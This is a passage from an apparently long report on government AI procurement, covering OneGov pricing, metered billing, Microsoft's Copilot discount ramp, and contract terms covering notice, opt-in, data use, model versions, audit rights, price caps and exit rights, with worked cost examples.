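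Agencies also had to plan without knowing the new price. The first offers began to expire on 30 September 2026. Cesario, Leffler and Wang, who work at the software company Datadog, point out in their post *Beyond the $1 AI era* that this was the last day of the government's financial year. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, had said in December 2025 that he expected vendors to base the new prices on how much agencies had used the tools. That would be open and factual, as he hoped, but it would also let vendors learn how much each agency relied on their products before negotiating.

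The new terms were better than Tillipman's warning would suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a deal with no minimum purchase, no licence fee (normally $15 per user per month) and a 50% discount on usage for 27 months. An agency whose staff stopped using the product would pay nothing. Anthropic's agreement is similar, with a smaller discount. Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) links both agreements to the wider shift from per-seat to usage-based pricing.

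One reason may be that agencies had alternatives. At the per-agency prices, one agency could have tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a total of $2.47, and people who have used three assistants depend less on any one of them. By contrast, the White House Offer gave agencies one company's products and its consultants to install them.

Agencies' bills can still grow under both new agreements. The discounts are percentages off prices that the vendors set, so they protect agencies from a rise in list prices only if the contracts also cap those prices. Even at today's prices, an employee whose metered use would cost more than about $32 a month at the ordinary rate costs the agency more at half price than the $191 a year it used to pay for a flat-rate ChatGPT seat.

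Google has kept its first price of $0.47. The offer ran out on 15 November 2026, and Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the company extended it to the end of February, having already extended it once in September. Carahsoft had told customers on its product page that they must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended. Google may be waiting to see how agencies respond to metered prices, or it may want more of them to use Gemini before it charges. It declined to comment.

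A $1 starting price also makes net revenue retention (NRR) meaningless for these customers. An agency that pays $1 one year and $100,000 the next has an NRR of 10,000,000%, and almost all of the second payment counts as expansion revenue. But the OneGov deal can't explain Anthropic's reported 900% NRR, because that figure is for 30 September and the metered terms began later.

### A yearly budget and a monthly meter

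GSA's acting head of purchasing, Laura Stanton, called charging by use "the next logical step" now that agencies rely on AI in regular work. Charging by use moves the financial risk of heavy use to the agency, whose budget is fixed. Tracy Woo, a Forrester analyst, warned in August 2026 that a small group of power users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

Suppose an agency of 1,000 people budgets $120,000 for the year, or $10 per person each month. If 950 of them use $5 worth of AI a month and 50 use $200 worth, the bill is $14,750 a month and the money runs out early in the ninth month. A private company could find more money mid-year, but a federal agency generally can't spend more than Congress has given it, so it has to move funds from elsewhere, ration the tool or switch it off.

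An agency can prevent this with a spending limit. GSA's *Buy SI* advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.) OpenAI offers spend controls and estimates of future use, so an agency without its own analysts may use the vendor's forecast to decide how much money to request.

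### Microsoft's three-year ramp

Microsoft's offer follows the pattern of its earlier security upgrades more closely than the other offers do. Microsoft gave Copilot free for a year to agencies on G5, the most expensive of its main government packages. Agencies on the cheaper G3 could upgrade to G5 at 70% off the price difference for the first year, so the free Copilot also gave them a reason to buy the higher tier.

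Planet Technologies' *How Microsoft's OneGov Makes Copilot Possible (and Affordable)*, a reseller's blog post, calculates the cost for an agency with 1,000 users on G5. The last row below adds a fourth year, assuming the discounts end and the earlier prices return.

| Year | Microsoft 365 G5 | Copilot | Total | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $644,040 | $0 | $644,040 | |
| 2 | $483,030 | $184,715 | $667,745 | +4% |
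| 3 | $483,030 | $277,072 | $760,102 | +14% |
| 4, at the old prices | $644,040 | $369,430 | $1,013,470 | +33% |

In the fourth year the agency would pay 57% more than in the first for the same two products. Microsoft's NRR from the agency would be 104%, 114% and 133% in successive years without any new function. A new AI tool can therefore raise NRR for three years after the vendor turns it on.

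The smallest increase comes in the second year, when the agency first has to pay for Copilot. Copilot costs $184,715 that year, but the discount on G5 offsets most of that, so the total rises by only $23,705. Carahsoft lists the two discounts together as one suite. If an agency has to keep both products to get the discounts, dropping Copilot in the second year would save it only $23,705. An official comparing the two totals would probably conclude that Copilot was nearly free.

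Planet Technologies says the gradual price rise helps agencies budget, since it gives them time to measure Copilot's effect and request the money. That is an advantage over a single price jump. Microsoft also committed $20m to support services, according to its *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025). But agencies had to opt in by 30 September 2026 to get the later discounts, so an agency that waited for evidence from others risked losing the 50% discount on its second year of Copilot.

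### Did cheap access lead to more use?

Published figures mostly count people who have access to the tools, whether or not they use them. OpenAI's September announcement refers to more than a million government employees with access to ChatGPT, but a month earlier a spokesperson quoted by FedScoop called a similar number "users". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal AI use has grown faster in recent years but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies. A price of $1 removes the cost of the licence, but agencies still have to approve the tool's security, train people and decide what data it may read, and small agencies have the fewest staff for this work.

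Federal use of AI was also growing before OneGov. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The $1 offers came a year later, so they can't have started the growth, though they may have determined which companies benefited from it.

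Usage under the new metered prices will measure demand better than access under the old ones did, because an agency that pays by the token and keeps using ChatGPT wants it, or at least its staff do. But the metered terms began only in October and November 2026, so there is little data to compare yet. Staff might also keep using AI tools even if agencies withdrew them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

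In April 2026, ProPublica compared the OneGov prices with Microsoft's earlier offer and drew the lesson that there is no free lunch. On the evidence so far, the comparison fits Microsoft's Copilot offer best. OpenAI and Anthropic did start charging, as one would expect from ProPublica's history, but they did not require a minimum purchase.

### What auditors have found

GAO's earlier audits help explain why agencies find it hard to cut subscriptions. In January 2024 it reported that ten vendors accounted for the majority of the most widely used software licences at 24 large federal agencies. It could not determine which products people used most, because the agencies' data were incomplete and inconsistent. Vendors may bundle several products into one licence, and an agency may not have separate usage figures for each one.

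An agency in that position can't show that its staff ignore the AI in a bundle, so it has no evidence to support asking for a lower price. It also can't easily tell whether it has bought too many licences. Vendors normally have the usage figures, as Axon does for its AI products.

In a November 2024 GAO report on vendors' licence restrictions, officials at five of the six agencies examined said the restrictions had affected their use of cloud computing, for example by raising costs or limiting their choice of cloud provider. If a licence costs more to run on a rival's cloud, an agency has a reason to keep buying from the vendor even when the rival's AI is better.

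### Britain's national agreement

British public bodies can buy Microsoft products under a five-year agreement that the government's central purchasing agency negotiated with the company. It began in November 2024 and covers Copilot as well as Microsoft 365 and Azure. The agreement sets common terms, and each organisation decides what to buy and pays for it.

Britain had the same reason as GSA to negotiate centrally, since one large buyer gets a better price for a product than many separate buyers do. The drawback is also the same, because once a government has agreed terms for one company's AI, a department that wants another company's has more work to do and may have to run its own competition.

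But some British departments measured Copilot before they spent heavily on it. HMRC can compare its renewal price with the time saving it estimated in its randomised trial. American agencies mostly got access to AI tools before measuring their value, at a price too low to make anyone ask whether they were worth it. An agency that paid a dollar for the first year needs to collect that evidence while already subscribed.

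## Which contract terms control what is switched on?

An agency that tests an AI tool after subscribing can act on the results only if its contract gives it a right to refuse. Microsoft tells administrators about new functions without asking for their consent, and Axon's standard contract doesn't promise notice. Customers can negotiate better terms, and the table gives sample wording for six.

| Term | Sample wording |
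|---|---|
| Notice | The vendor will give 30 days' written notice of any new AI function, what it does and what data it uses. |
| Off until agreed | New AI functions stay off until a named official turns them on in writing. |
| Signed amendment | The vendor will not supply a new function until both parties have signed an amendment describing it. |
| Purpose and data | The vendor will use the customer's data only for the functions listed here, and will not train any model on it without signed consent. |
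| Fixed version | The vendor will keep the present model in service until the customer has had 30 days to test its replacement. |
| Logs and audit | The vendor will record every change to the customer's settings and let the customer inspect the records. |

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers and releases an AI function that adds $5,000 a year to the bill of each customer that has it. Two hundred customers would ask for it, 100 would refuse it and 700 would never decide. If the function is on unless the customer objects, the vendor collects $4.5m a year from 900 customers. If it is off until the customer agrees, the vendor collects $1.0m from 200. The $3.5m difference comes entirely from the 700 undecided customers.

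Notice alone changes much less. If notice prompts 200 of the undecided customers to decide and half of those refuse, the vendor still collects $4.0m. Even an off switch saves the customer money only if the function is priced separately, which the AI in Microsoft's and Axon's bundles is not.

### Notice before a new AI feature

White House budget director Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features to a service already under contract. His memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), sets federal policy on buying AI.

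GSA has proposed a stricter rule for contracts in which a language model processes government data. Vendors would have to give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change, such as replacing the model (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A vendor that found a change had made the answers less accurate, more biased or less safe would have seven days to report it.

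A notice requirement keeps the vendor from letting staff get used to a function before anyone has assessed it. It works only if somebody reads the notice, which is hard when Microsoft adds about 21 features a week. The method of delivery matters too. In *Approval of a Contract with Axon Enterprise*, Wentworth (2026), the district attorney of Clackamas County, Oregon, asked the county's commissioners to approve a ten-year contract that includes Axon's August 2025 terms. Under those terms, a notice takes effect as soon as Axon posts it on the customer's Axon evidence site, so it can take effect before anyone at the county has logged in.

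A customer may also get notice without any right to refuse. Axon can amend the AI appendix to the Clackamas contract by giving 30 days' notice of a substantive change, and a customer that keeps using Axon's devices and services accepts the new version. Thirty days isn't realistically enough time for a prosecutor's office to stop using the system that holds its evidence.

### Off until the customer agrees

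Under an opt-in clause, a vendor earns nothing for a feature from undecided customers, so it has to persuade them. Axon already uses opt-in for some functions. Its body cameras can use Wi-Fi signals to work out where an officer is inside a building, but only if both Axon and the customer enable the feature. Customers must also agree to written terms before joining the upper tier of Axon's data programme, which gives the company broader rights to use their recordings.

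The clause works only if the right person has to agree. Under the August 2025 contract, Axon and a customer can start a free trial of a new product at any time by agreeing to a trial quote. A police chief may be able to accept one without asking the council, and officers may have used the product for months by the time the council sees a price. The sample wording therefore refers to a named official, but a city that wants its council to decide would need to name the council instead.

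Vendors can also call a new function an improvement to an old one. Axon alone decides what counts as an enhancement to its records software. An opt-in clause therefore needs its own definition of a new function, which might cover any function that writes text, identifies people or uses data the earlier version did not use. Without that definition, a customer's consent to transcription in 2025 could also cover automatic summaries in 2027.

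### A signed amendment in Fulshear, Texas

In late 2023, the city of Fulshear, Texas, drew up an agreement to buy eight TASER weapons from Axon, with holsters, batteries and extended warranties, for $16,152.80. Under the City of Fulshear's *Agreement for Sole Source Proprietary Product and Service* (2023), Axon "will not implement any changes or any new services" until the city has signed an amended agreement. An Axon lawyer signed the original agreement that December, but the city manager's signature line is blank in the city's published copy.

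Axon's standard terms, which are attached to the agreement, contain the opposite rule. Section 10 of that version lets Axon change the design of any device or service without telling the customer. The city ranked its own document above Axon's, so the city's terms prevail wherever the two conflict. It also expressly struck out Axon's automatic five-year renewal and the clause making Axon's document the entire agreement.

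Fulshear did not strike out section 10, but it introduced its list of deleted provisions with the words "without limitation", so it could argue that section 10 is deleted too. Axon could reasonably reply that "any changes" means only changes to the agreement's terms, because the ban comes straight after a sentence about those. If a court agreed, Axon could alter a product without changing the agreement, and the two documents would not conflict.

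The words "any new services" are harder to avoid, but they may not cover new features in existing software. If Fulshear later bought Axon's evidence system on the same terms, a separate report-writing product would be a new service and would need a signature. Automatic summaries inside the evidence system might not need one, because they could count as a new function of a service the city already had. The city could close this gap by adding two sentences, one deleting section 10 by number and one defining a change as any alteration to what a device or service does.

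By signing Axon's quote, the customer also agrees to join Axon's data programme. Fulshear's own terms don't address that use of data, so there may be no conflict in which they would override Axon's. Eight stun guns produce few records, but the same paragraph would matter a great deal in a quote for body cameras.

There is no evidence that Fulshear has ever had to enforce the clause, which has little to apply to because the purchase included no AI software. The agreement shows that Axon will accept such a term from a small customer in a $16,000 sale, but whether it would do so in a large software contract is unknown.

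Requiring an amendment removes the vendor's reward for switching on functions that nobody requested, but each amendment also gives the vendor a chance to sell. If the vendor persuades the city to sign, its net revenue retention (NRR) rises just as it would have without the clause.

The Clackamas contract is much larger, at $1,946,228 over ten years, and it does include AI. Wentworth recommended it partly because quarterly updates would improve the tools his office uses to prepare cases. There could be about 40 rounds of updates before the contract ends in 2036. The county attached its own addendum, which takes precedence over Axon's terms, as Fulshear's document does. But the addendum is a form last revised in April 2019 and contains nothing about new functions, so no county term conflicts with Axon's right to change features without notice. That right had also expanded from "design changes"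 in 2023 to "design or feature changes" by August 2025.

### Limits on purpose and on data

A vendor that can train on its customers' records can use them to build the next product it sells to those customers. Vought limits this for US agencies by requiring their contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or the AI's output, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

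GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, proposed a broader ban on vendors using government data to inform their advertising, sales or business decisions. The draft counts logs and metadata produced by the AI as government data, but excludes technical figures such as token counts if they contain nothing about how the government uses the system. The ban might stop a vendor from planning its next sales call using an agency's AI activity, which Axon's terms allow Axon to track. The June version keeps the ban and also prohibits selling the data.

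Defaults can weaken opt-in promises. Axon's August 2025 AI appendix made its data programme opt-in, but another appendix to the same contract already put every customer in the basic tier unless the customer withdrew. The change by July 2026 was to the notice given before a new use of the data, which fell from at least 30 days to 15.

Limits on purpose can also fail when the vendor describes the purpose. The AI appendix presented to the City of Santa Ana limits use of Axon's AI functions to what the agreement "or applicable documentation" describes. Axon writes the documentation, so it can add a permitted purpose by updating a manual. A customer that wants a real limit has to list the permitted functions in its own schedule to the contract.

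GSA's draft also widens what the customer can do by barring the AI from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although the vendor need not retrain its model to comply. A model company that bars some uses for safety reasons might have to allow them for a federal agency.

### Fixed model versions

The terms above govern which functions a customer has, but a vendor can also replace the model behind a function without changing what the customer sees on screen. The new model may be more powerful or just cheaper to run, and lower running costs give a vendor that charges a flat fee a reason to switch. A fixed-version clause prevents the switch until the customer has checked the new model's results.

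Vought encouraged but did not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version and return to the old one if the new one falls short. Under GSA's March draft, a vendor would have to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to both the old and new models, so they can compare them, for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one.

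Retesting takes more preparation than the clause suggests. Suppose an agency uses AI to sort letters and keeps 200 hand-sorted letters for testing. If the old model gets 20 wrong and the new one gets 28 wrong, errors have risen 40%, but with so few letters the rise may well be chance. With 1,000 letters and a rise from 100 errors to 140, chance would be an unlikely explanation. An agency that starts collecting test cases when the notice arrives will probably run out of time.

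Under Vought's memorandum, agencies that run their own tests must use data that they have chosen, that resembles real use and that the vendor can't see. Otherwise a vendor could tune a model to the test. Vendors must also give agencies the access and time they need for the tests.

The clause is weakest when the vendor rents its model from another company. Axon can promise a police department that a version will stay in service, but it can't keep that promise if the company that makes the model withdraws it. The customer can then demand, at most, that Axon switch off the function until the customer has tested the replacement.

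### Logs and audit rights

Vendors usually know more than their customers about which functions are on and who uses them. A log of settings reduces that advantage. In Mountain View, a monthly list of changed settings might have revealed Flock's nationwide search setting while it was still active.

Clackamas County's general audit clause requires Axon to keep records relating to its performance for six years after the contract ends and to let the county examine and copy them. The clause covers accounts and "any other records", but it doesn't require Axon to log new functions or what the AI produced, so the county can inspect such logs only if Axon makes them.

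GSA's March draft would have required vendors to record and justify each time a person looked at government data, and to show agencies those records. The June version would require vendors to log how they process data without capturing the data itself. That protects privacy, but a defence lawyer couldn't use a log showing that an officer generated a report at 14:05 to find out which sentences the software wrote. A police department would do better to keep the software's drafts in its own evidence system and ask the vendor only for a log of activity.

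Audits take staff, and vendors can withhold the most revealing material. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposal, vendors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. An agency can still learn a lot without that material by testing the system with its own cases. No published audit shows a public body using such a clause to catch an AI function that a vendor had switched on without permission.

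### Which official templates are binding?

Several governments have published terms for buyers to copy. M-25-22 is the only one of the five below that public bodies must already follow.

| Template | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | In force for US federal agencies | Requires data limits and testing rights; notice and version control are optional |
| GSA's AI clause | Proposed, with no effective date | Notice, data limits, overlap between models, logs |
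| GovAI Coalition templates | Voluntary | A fact sheet for vendors to complete and a model vendor agreement |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Record-keeping, human oversight and audit, with a lighter set for lower-risk AI |
| Australia's model clauses | Voluntary | Sellers' use of AI in their work, and AI systems made for agencies |

Vought's memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to renewal options exercised after that date, so it covers an older subscription once the agency renews. It binds only agencies, so a vendor does not breach its contract when an agency omits a required term. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, describes the memorandum as guidance, but agencies must follow parts of it.

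GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), is a request for comments, due by 3 August. GSA planned to consider the comments before deciding whether to adopt the clause, either through formal rulemaking or through a "deviation", a quicker departure from the standard rules. The clause is not binding until GSA does one of these. The March draft allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the data and change-notice paragraphs for a single order, so a vendor in a strong position might have negotiated them away.

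The GovAI Coalition is a network of American public agencies, mostly local, that San José, California, started in 2023. Its templates suit a city like Fulshear better than M-25-22 or GSA's clause, because no federal purchasing rule requires a city to use either of those. The EU clauses come from a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports. They leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer has to attach them to one. Australia's clauses come from its Digital Transformation Agency. All three sets of terms bind a vendor only after it signs a contract that includes them, and no published case shows a buyer enforcing them over a new AI function.

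The two American federal documents leave a large gap by excluding AI embedded in a common commercial product "such as a word processor", which is how Microsoft delivered Copilot Chat to its subscribers. Vought tells agencies to consider whether such a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. Word with a built-in assistant probably meets both criteria and is exempt, while the separate $30 Copilot module probably isn't, since AI is its main purpose.

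GSA would also exempt AI that is "incidental" to the purchase, but it doesn't define the word, as Crowell & Moring point out. The exemptions make sense for spelling checkers, and without them an agency might have to apply the full clause to every office program it buys. But they leave agencies least protected in the products where vendors add AI by default for the most users.

### What vendors object to, and how to answer it

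Vendors can switch on functions for one account at a time even when all their customers share the same code, as Axon does with Wi-Fi positioning. This weakens their most practical objection, that they can't run a different product for each customer on a shared system. A clause should therefore control when a function becomes available to the customer's staff and leave the vendor free to update the underlying software.

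Model versions are harder to separate because each takes computing capacity. Suppose an old model costs $50,000 a month to run, however many customers use it, and 400 customers share it. A 30-day overlap then costs $125 per customer. If one customer keeps the old version after the other 399 have moved, the vendor spends the whole $50,000 a month on that customer. A vendor can therefore offer everyone a fixed overlap at little cost, but an open-ended right to refuse the new version may cost more than the contract is worth. A customer that needs more than 30 days could pay for the extra time or have the right to switch the function off.

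Security fixes can't wait 30 days, because an attacker who learns of a flaw may use it the same day. GSA's June draft allows emergency changes with immediate notice. A city could write: "The vendor may fix a security flaw at once if the fix adds no function and no new use of data, and will report it within seven days." The conditions limit the exemption to the repair itself, which matters because vendors often release security tools and AI features together, as Microsoft did in its July 2026 package.

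The strongest objection to requiring 30 days' notice of changes comes from companies that build on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for firms that sell to the US government, points out that such a company often learns of a change only when the model's maker publishes release notes, so it can't give notice 30 days ahead. The Coalition asks GSA to require notice only of changes that the seller knows about or could reasonably discover.

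That wording is fair to sellers, but it would leave agencies without notice in the cases where they know least. GSA could limit the seller's duty to what the seller can control by requiring it to pass on any notice it receives within, say, three working days. GSA could also let the agency suspend the function until it has tested the new model. The Coalition's own alternative may be better still. Under it, GSA would negotiate terms directly with the model companies and publish a list of those that accept, so each seller would not have to bargain with a much larger supplier.

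The Coalition also objects to the cost of logging. It says the draft would make a contractor's staff log every use of ordinary AI tools in their work, and that disclosing which models the contractor uses would be enough. That seems right for a consultant who drafts a memo with ChatGPT, but not for software that writes police reports, where a record of each use is essential. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked for the rules to be phased in and for a lighter compliance burden. Both groups represent sellers, and neither objection is a reason to drop notice or opt-in for functions that the seller itself controls.

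### Laws that require a public vote

A contract's terms protect a city only as long as the officials who manage the contract are willing to enforce them. Some American cities and counties have therefore passed laws governing the use of surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first such ordinance in 2016, and the ACLU has promoted a model version. Under a typical ordinance, the police must publish a policy for each surveillance technology, get the council's approval in a public vote and report each year on how they used it.

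Many of these laws also require a new council vote before the police use an approved technology in a way the council has not approved. A law that covered only purchases would miss features added to an existing subscription, such as Flock's search by description.

San Diego's council passed such a law in 2022 after a dispute over streetlight sensors. The city began installing the sensors in 2016 and presented them mainly as a way to save energy and study traffic. They included cameras, and in 2018 police began using the video in investigations. Residents objected that they had not been consulted, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors switched off until the city had rules for them. When the police proposed new streetlight cameras with plate readers in 2023, they needed a public vote, which they won.

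The mayor's order stopped the original function before the law existed, so the case is better evidence that a vote is needed than that a vote is effective. The 2023 vote also shows that a council may approve what the police ask for. The law then had the same problem as contract notices, because San Diego had far more existing technology than it could review within the year allowed. The council extended the deadline and later narrowed the ordinance.

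Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further under a similar law. Its council had approved Flock's plate readers but voted in October 2025 to pause them over concerns about who could obtain the data. The city ended the contract that December after learning that Flock had installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge.

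## Which contract terms limit what the customer pays and let it leave?

Cambridge ended its whole contract with Flock in response to two unexpected cameras. Most customers who dislike an addition would rather keep the product without paying for the addition. An off switch doesn't lower the price of a bundle, so customers also need contract terms that limit what they pay and let them leave.

A vendor can estimate its gain from a new feature by multiplying the extra yearly payment, the share of customers who will end up paying it, and the number of years before they can stop. A cap on price increases lowers the extra payment, a right to drop parts of a package lowers the share who pay, and a right to leave early reduces the number of years. A vendor can still do well under all three terms if customers want the feature enough to buy it.

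### A renewal with and without a cap

Suppose a company pays $480 a year for each of its 1,000 users of an office program, or $480,000 in total. When the three-year contract ends, the vendor replaces the package with one that includes AI and costs 25% more. The company's new bill depends on the terms it negotiated in the original contract.

| What the old contract allows | Yearly bill | Three-year bill |
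|---|---|---|
| No protection | $600,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The company can decline the AI, but the vendor raises the price of the rest by 20% | $576,000 | $1,728,000 |
| A 5% cap on the old package, which the vendor withdraws | $600,000 | $1,800,000 |
| A 5% cap that also covers replacement packages, and a right to decline the AI | $504,000 | $1,512,000 |

The terms in the last row save the company $96,000 a year, or $288,000 over three years. The vendor's NRR from this customer is 105% instead of 125%. If the contract allows a 5% rise every year instead of only at renewal, the bill reaches $555,660 in the third year and the three-year saving shrinks to about $211,000.

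A cap that covers replacement packages would hold the bill at $504,000 even if the company had to take the AI. The vendor would then earn nothing extra by including the AI and would probably sell it as a separate module. If a third of such customers bought the module at $96 per user, the vendor would collect an average of $32,000 a year per customer, compared with $96,000 if it could include the AI and charge every customer for it.

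The $288,000 is a saving only if the company didn't want the AI. The AI costs $96 a year per employee, or $8 a month, so an employee whose time costs $40 an hour has to save 12 minutes a month to cover the price. A company with a right to decline the feature should still try it first.

Exceptions can make a cap on price increases nearly useless. Axon, for example, limits increases on automatic renewals to 3% a year, but the limit doesn't cover a TASER plan bought on its own.

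### Separate prices and the right to drop a part

A separate price for each part of a bundle saves the customer money only if that price comes off the bill when the customer refuses the part. Even then, a vendor could price the office programs in the example at $595 and the AI at $5, and almost no customer would bother to decline the AI.

Microsoft included Teams by default in its office packages, and Slack, which makes a rival program, complained to the European Commission. *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* sets out the Commission's preliminary finding that this practice had broken competition law since at least April 2019. Microsoft began selling some packages without Teams, but the Commission thought this was not enough. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft, which had agreed to widen some of the price differences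 between packages with and without Teams by 50%.

Since November 2025, Microsoft has had to price Microsoft 365 E3 and E5 without Teams at least €8 ($8.55) per user per month below the versions with it. Microsoft must also charge at least €8 for the full version of Teams on its own, so it can't sell Teams at a very low price to customers who chose the cheaper package. A company with 1,000 people on E3 who already use another meeting program saves $102,600 a year at list price by choosing the version without Teams.

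Customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) that buy directly from Microsoft can also switch to the package without Teams during a multi-year contract. For five years, they can do this at each annual order and keep their percentage discount. Resellers can choose whether to offer their customers the same right.

The commitments set a minimum difference between the two prices but leave Microsoft free to raise both. When it raised both versions of E3 by $3 in July 2026, the price rose 8% for customers with Teams and, if the difference was at the minimum, 11% for those without it. The commitments don't cover Copilot. They also took effect six and a half years after April 2019, and by then many offices had built their meetings around Teams.

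SAP, a German company whose software manages firms' finances and personnel, settled a case about dropping unused licences in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns* lists when customers can now cancel licences and their support fees. For example, a customer that cuts its workforce by at least 10% over two years may drop 10% of its licences. Under that wording, a company that used AI to do the same work with 30% fewer people would still pay for 90% of its licences. The commitments apply worldwide for ten years, but only to software that customers run on their own machines.

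### Ceilings on metered bills

In an earlier example, a vendor turned on email summaries for a firm of 200 people and charged $17,600 a month for them. If the firm normally spends $8,000 a month on metered AI and its contract caps that spending at $10,000, the vendor can gain at most $2,000 a month by turning the summaries on.

But the ceiling can also cut off the AI that staff rely on. With the summaries running, the firm spends about $1,160 each working day and reaches the $10,000 ceiling on the ninth, when everything stops. An alert at $8,000 would give the administrator less than two working days to find the cause. A separate ceiling for each function would stop the summaries and let the rest continue.

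A spending ceiling limits only the total bill. Haritha Khandabattu of the research firm Gartner said that vendors reprice credits and rename the units they charge for in the middle of a contract (Slater-Robins, 2026, *Why enterprise software is becoming harder*). The contract should therefore also fix the price per task or token for its full term.

Axon's standard contract does not cap what a customer pays. Under section 3, Axon may charge more if a customer exceeds the use it bought, and it promises to notify the customer of the charge "as soon as reasonably practicable". A department could therefore learn of the extra charge after incurring it. The department could ask for a term saying that it owes nothing above the agreed amount unless it approves the charge in writing.

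### Paying for features that never arrive

Axon's standard contract rules out refunds for products that arrive late, makes payments non-cancelable, and bars customers from withholding any part of an invoice. Axon refunds prepaid money if a customer ends the contract over a breach that Axon has failed to correct, but a late product probably isn't a breach, because the contract states that some products may not be available when the customer buys.

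A better clause would price each product separately and start charging for it on delivery. Suppose a city pays $1,000,000 a year for a plan, including $200,000 for future products, and those products arrive 18 months late. Under Axon's terms, the city has paid $300,000 for products it didn't yet have. If payment started on delivery, the vendor would lose that $300,000, so it would have a strong reason to finish on time or to release something unfinished. The city should therefore pay only once the product has passed a test that both sides agreed on in advance.

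SAP's customers gained the right in 2026 to end their licences and support fees after a failed installation project if SAP was responsible for the failure. Large software projects usually fail for several reasons, so customers and SAP will probably disagree about who was responsible.

### How soon can the customer leave?

The longer a customer has to stay, the more a vendor earns from a price increase the customer regrets accepting. Automatic renewal adds years without anyone making a decision. A customer can strike out the renewal clause, as Fulshear did, or require the vendor to send a reminder and a price quote several months before the renewal deadline.

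Additions can extend a contract too. The Commission preliminarily found that SAP systematically extended the initial period in which customers couldn't end their support, and SAP has promised not to start a new period for every extra licence. Suppose the company in the renewal example has six months left on its contract and buys a $20,000 module. If that purchase restarts the three-year term, it commits the company to another two and a half years at $480,000 a year, or $1.2m. The vendor would have good reason to offer the module almost free. A clause making every addition end on the same date as the main contract removes that incentive.

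Termination for convenience lets a party end a contract even if the other side has done nothing wrong. US federal agencies usually have this right because the standard terms for their commercial purchases include it. In the renewal example, the vendor earns $600,000 a year from a customer that accepts the package with AI and $504,000 from one with a capped price. When customers can leave at any time, adding the AI to the package earns the vendor more than the capped price only if fewer than 16% of them leave because of it. The right is worth much less to a customer that has no good alternative to the vendor.

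Free data export lowers *s*, the cost of switching, in the formula for the highest price a customer will accept. The 200-seat firm described earlier would pay up to $130,000 when switching cost it the equivalent of $20,000 a year. If a free export in a usable format cuts that cost to $12,000, the most the firm would pay falls to $122,000. For AI products, the export should cover files as well as the workflows, instructions and permissions that staff have built around the software.

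### What the vendor asks for in return

Vendors charge more for contracts that let the customer leave sooner. Suppose the vendor in the example offers three years at $480 per user per year, or one year at a time at $528. The company pays $1,440,000 over three years under the long contract and $1,584,000 if it renews the short one twice at the same price. If it leaves after the first year, the short contract costs $528,000 and the long one still costs $1,440,000. The short contract has the lower expected cost if the company thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that it will want to leave after a year.

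Forrester advises Anthropic's customers to resist long contracts, which makes sense when the best model changes every few months. The argument is weaker for ordinary office software, and a long contract can protect the customer's price, as it did for firms that renewed just before Microsoft's July 2026 increase. The best contract for a customer fixes the price for three years and lets it leave after each year, but a vendor will want something in return.

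A vendor may also charge a higher opening price in exchange for a cap on renewal increases. If the vendor would otherwise raise the price 25% at the first renewal, a 5% cap saves the company money over the six years as long as the opening price rises from $480 to less than about $527. The cap is worth less if the vendor had planned a much smaller increase, and a customer usually can't know what the vendor has planned.

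### Paying only for results

A customer that pays by result pays nothing for a feature that produces no results. In the renewal example, the AI costs $96,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. At $1 per result, the vendor would have to deliver 96,000 results a year, or eight per user each month, to earn as much.

Even for customer service queries, where both sides can count the results, the contract has to define success. A customer could refuse to pay for a query if the same person returns with the same problem within seven days, and could cap the yearly bill to fit its budget.

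If a police department paid for report-writing software by results, the obvious result to pay for would be hours saved. To count those hours, the department has to know how long its officers would have taken without the software. In Manchester, that required a randomised trial. The trial found no time saved, so Axon would have earned nothing under such a contract.

Axon's standard terms would also make it harder for a department to pay by result. They bar customers from using Axon's products to monitor the products' performance, or for benchmarking, except where the agreement authorises it. The ban is probably aimed at competitors, but a department that wanted to pay this way should get written permission to measure performance.

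Paying a vendor for some results is dangerous even though they are easy to count. If a city paid a plate-reader company for each traffic stop, the company would earn more by sending more alerts, including wrong ones. Paying for each recovered stolen car would be safer, although police would have found some of those cars anyway.

### Who has obtained these terms?

Public records show more about which customers obtained these terms than about how much those customers saved. Fulshear removed automatic renewal from a $16,000 Axon purchase, which is too small and recent to show a saving. Denver got stricter data terms from Flock after the city council rejected an extension, which suggests that an approaching end date can help a customer get better terms.

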